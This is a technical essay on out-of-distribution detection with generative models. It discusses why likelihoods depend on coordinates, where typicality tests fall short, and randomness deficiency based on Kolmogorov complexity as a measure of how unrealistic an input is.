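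Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution unchanged. Two flows could both turn photographs into perfect Gaussian noise but place different photographs near the centre. The results of latent-space tests, such as the one in *The Signal in the Noise*, therefore depend on which of these maps training finds.

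Ordinary image processing can also change densities a great deal. Cameras usually store brightness as roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light's intensity. Converting the stored values back to intensity leaves the scene unchanged but squeezes dark shades together and spreads bright ones apart. A uniform image with stored values at 10% of the maximum would gain 3.8 bits per dimension relative to one at 90%, which is over three times Glow's gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

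### Replies from support and discrete data

Zhang and colleagues reply that images of house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, so their density is zero under any change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs would make the distribution's density positive everywhere.

With that answer the theorem still holds, but it has little practical importance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, and a house number differs from the nearest possible photograph by 20% of that range in a typical coordinate. The house number's density is then nearly 300 bits per dimension below the photograph's. A change of coordinates could still reverse the order in principle, but the brightness conversion shifts densities by only a few bits. If the noiseless supports are far apart, no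 natural choice of coordinates is likely to reverse the order.

Another reply is that a stored image is one of a finite number of possible files, and renaming the files does not change their probabilities. Likewise, if a coin is biased towards heads, all heads is the most probable sequence of tosses, no matter how the sequences are labelled. The likelihood anomaly also appears in PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, so it is not simply a side effect of continuous coordinates.

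Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data. They argue that one must still make an arbitrary choice about how to divide the world into outcomes, such as how to split text into tokens. A camera that rounded light intensity instead of the stored brightness value would merge many dark shades into one, which would change the probabilities of dark images. This objection is weaker than the one for continuous data, because once the file format is fixed, every perfect model assigns the same probabilities.

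A ratio of two densities avoids the problem in continuous data, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. In coordinates that make the unfamiliar source uniform, the density of the in-distribution data equals p/q, so Bishop's rule becomes the best possible test. Järve and colleagues conjecture that such coordinates always exist. When q is known and positive throughout a convex region, the uniformising map that Le Lan and Dinh describe provides them. But finding them requires q, so choosing coordinates for Bishop's rule amounts to guessing q.

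Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. Its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869, while pixel likelihoods in earlier work scored between 0.52 and 0.58. With the datasets' roles reversed, the AUROC was 0.731. The classifier learned its features from labels, and the image cannot be recovered exactly from them. The improvement may therefore come as much from the information the classifier discards as from the new coordinates.

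### Typical sequences that look wrong

A typicality test can also fail to detect an obvious defect in discrete data, where the choice of coordinates doesn't matter. Theis considers a fair coin, for which every sequence of N tosses has probability 2^(−N). The negative log-probability of each sequence is exactly N bits, which is also the entropy, so the typical set contains every sequence. For N = 10, it contains 0000000000 as well as 1100010100, although the first would suggest that the coin is biased. Similarly, under a Gaussian model of images, a picture can be made typical by changing only its contrast, which doesn't make it look like noise.

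Theis concludes that typicality may be necessary for a realistic sample but is clearly not sufficient. It can be necessary only if log-likelihoods concentrate. They don't for a mixture of a fair and a biased coin, and nearly all long sequences from that mixture lie outside the typical set.

Stricter definitions of typicality help only partly. Strong typicality requires each symbol to appear in a sequence about as often as its probability implies. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) point out in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* that the sequence 101010… passes this test for a fair coin. If we treat a whole image x as a single symbol, the measure of strong typicality reduces to 2 − 2P(x), which depends only on the image's probability.

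A detector can also test for other properties. For example, the longest run of heads in 1,000 fair tosses is usually close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, but people who invent coin tosses tend to make their runs too short. Hamdi and colleagues turn this into a formal test, and note that the same can be done with any theorem about what random sequences almost always do. But Theis warns that a detector cannot test for every property. Being equal to one particular sequence is also a property, and an extremely improbable one, so a detector that tested for every such property would reject every input.

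### Randomness deficiency

Algorithmic information theory resolves this by counting only regularities that have a short description. Theis proposes to measure how unrealistic x is by its randomness deficiency, which uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program for x:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

The first term is the length of an ideal code for x designed for the distribution P. The deficiency is large when some program describes x in far fewer bits than that code does. For example, the ideal code for a fair coin uses 1,000 bits for any sequence of 1,000 tosses, but a program that prints 1,000 heads is very short, so the all-heads sequence has a deficiency of nearly 1,000.

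The biased coin shows how the measure differs from both density and typicality. The table assumes that each of the two regular sequences has a program of about 50 bits:

| 1,000 tosses of a coin with 75% heads | −log₂ P | K, roughly | U, roughly | In the typical set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 415 | 50 | 365 | No |
| 750 heads, then 250 tails | 811 | 50 | 761 | Yes |
| An ordinary sample | about 811 | about 811 | about 0 | Yes |

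Both sequences that Zhang and colleagues swapped have a large deficiency, because they are far too orderly to be believable coin tosses. The choice between them looked arbitrary because neither typicality nor probability measures how orderly a sequence is.

The measure also limits false alarms. Programs that mark their own end satisfy Kraft's inequality, so the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all x is at most 1. The average of 2^(U(x)) over samples from P is therefore also at most 1, and a sample has a deficiency of k bits or more with probability at most 2^(−k). Flagging deficiencies above 10 bits gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for any P.

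No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could search through all sequences in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would describe the sequence in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

A lossless compressor gives a usable approximation, because the compressed file, together with a decompressor of fixed length, is a program that outputs x. Hamdi and colleagues note that −log₂ P(x) minus the compressed size obeys the same inequality, as long as no compressed file is the beginning of another. The limit on false alarms therefore still holds if P is the true distribution, and a weak compressor only makes the test miss more outliers. Theis regards the complexity-corrected score of Serrà and colleagues as an approximation of this kind, and takes its success as support for the definition.

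Randomness deficiency is a likelihood ratio. Up to a constant, K(x) equals −log₂ S(x), where S is a mixture of all the distributions that a computer program can approximate, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best score if the unfamiliar source is drawn from that mixture. It also does nearly as well as any test designed for a particular source Q, with a shortfall of at most log₂(1/π_Q) bits, where π_Q is the weight of Q in the mixture.

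That shortfall is small for blank images and static, which have short descriptions, but it may be large for house numbers. With Glow as P, the divergence of SVHN from the model is at least 1,020 bits per image. If the shortest adequate description of the SVHN distribution took 10 million bits, the guarantee would be useless for a single image. The description counts only once for a whole batch, so the guarantee would become useful at around 10,000 images. The success of ordinary compressors suggests that house numbers have a shorter description than this.

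The impossibility theorem still applies. Theis gives the example of a source that replays a memorised set of real photographs. A description of that source must include every photograph in the set, so a single image from it has no unusual deficiency. A person who saw one of the photographs would reach the same conclusion.

### Density and the question of origin

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a generative model estimates p(x), whereas detection requires p(OOD | x), the probability that x came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability increases with the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine.

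The lemma explains why, in the paper's example of in-distribution data with mean 0 and OOD data with mean 2, both Gaussian, the true model detects OOD data worse than a model with its mean far to the left. The ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density is e^(2x − 2), so the best test flags large values of x, as the wrong model does. The true model flags values far from 0 in either direction, so it also raises false alarms on the left, where there is little OOD data to detect. The wrong model's advantage depends on the OOD source. If the OOD data had mean −2 instead, the true model would still have an AUROC of 0.86, but the wrong model's would be only 0.08.

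Most of the paper concerns detectors built from image classifiers, where the best test again depends on the OOD data. One common method measures how far an image's features are from those of the training data. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised this method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed the OOD images to find those directions. For one classifier, the 32 directions that worked best on one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others.

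Another example in the paper is a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, but equal numbers of dogs and cats. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a perfect model would tend to score dogs as more anomalous than cats. This difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to find images that show neither animal. The paper recommends modelling only the attributes that matter for the purpose, but notes that they may be hard to specify. It also says that typicality is closer than density to what users want, but that the choice between notions of typicality can be arbitrary.

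Identifying where an input came from does not show whether a predictor will handle it well. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on images that many people had labelled. The methods' ranking on OOD detection was largely different from their ranking on identifying avoidable prediction errors. The ideal score for OOD detection depends only on the two input distributions, so it stays the same regardless of what the predictor is used for or how serious its mistakes are.
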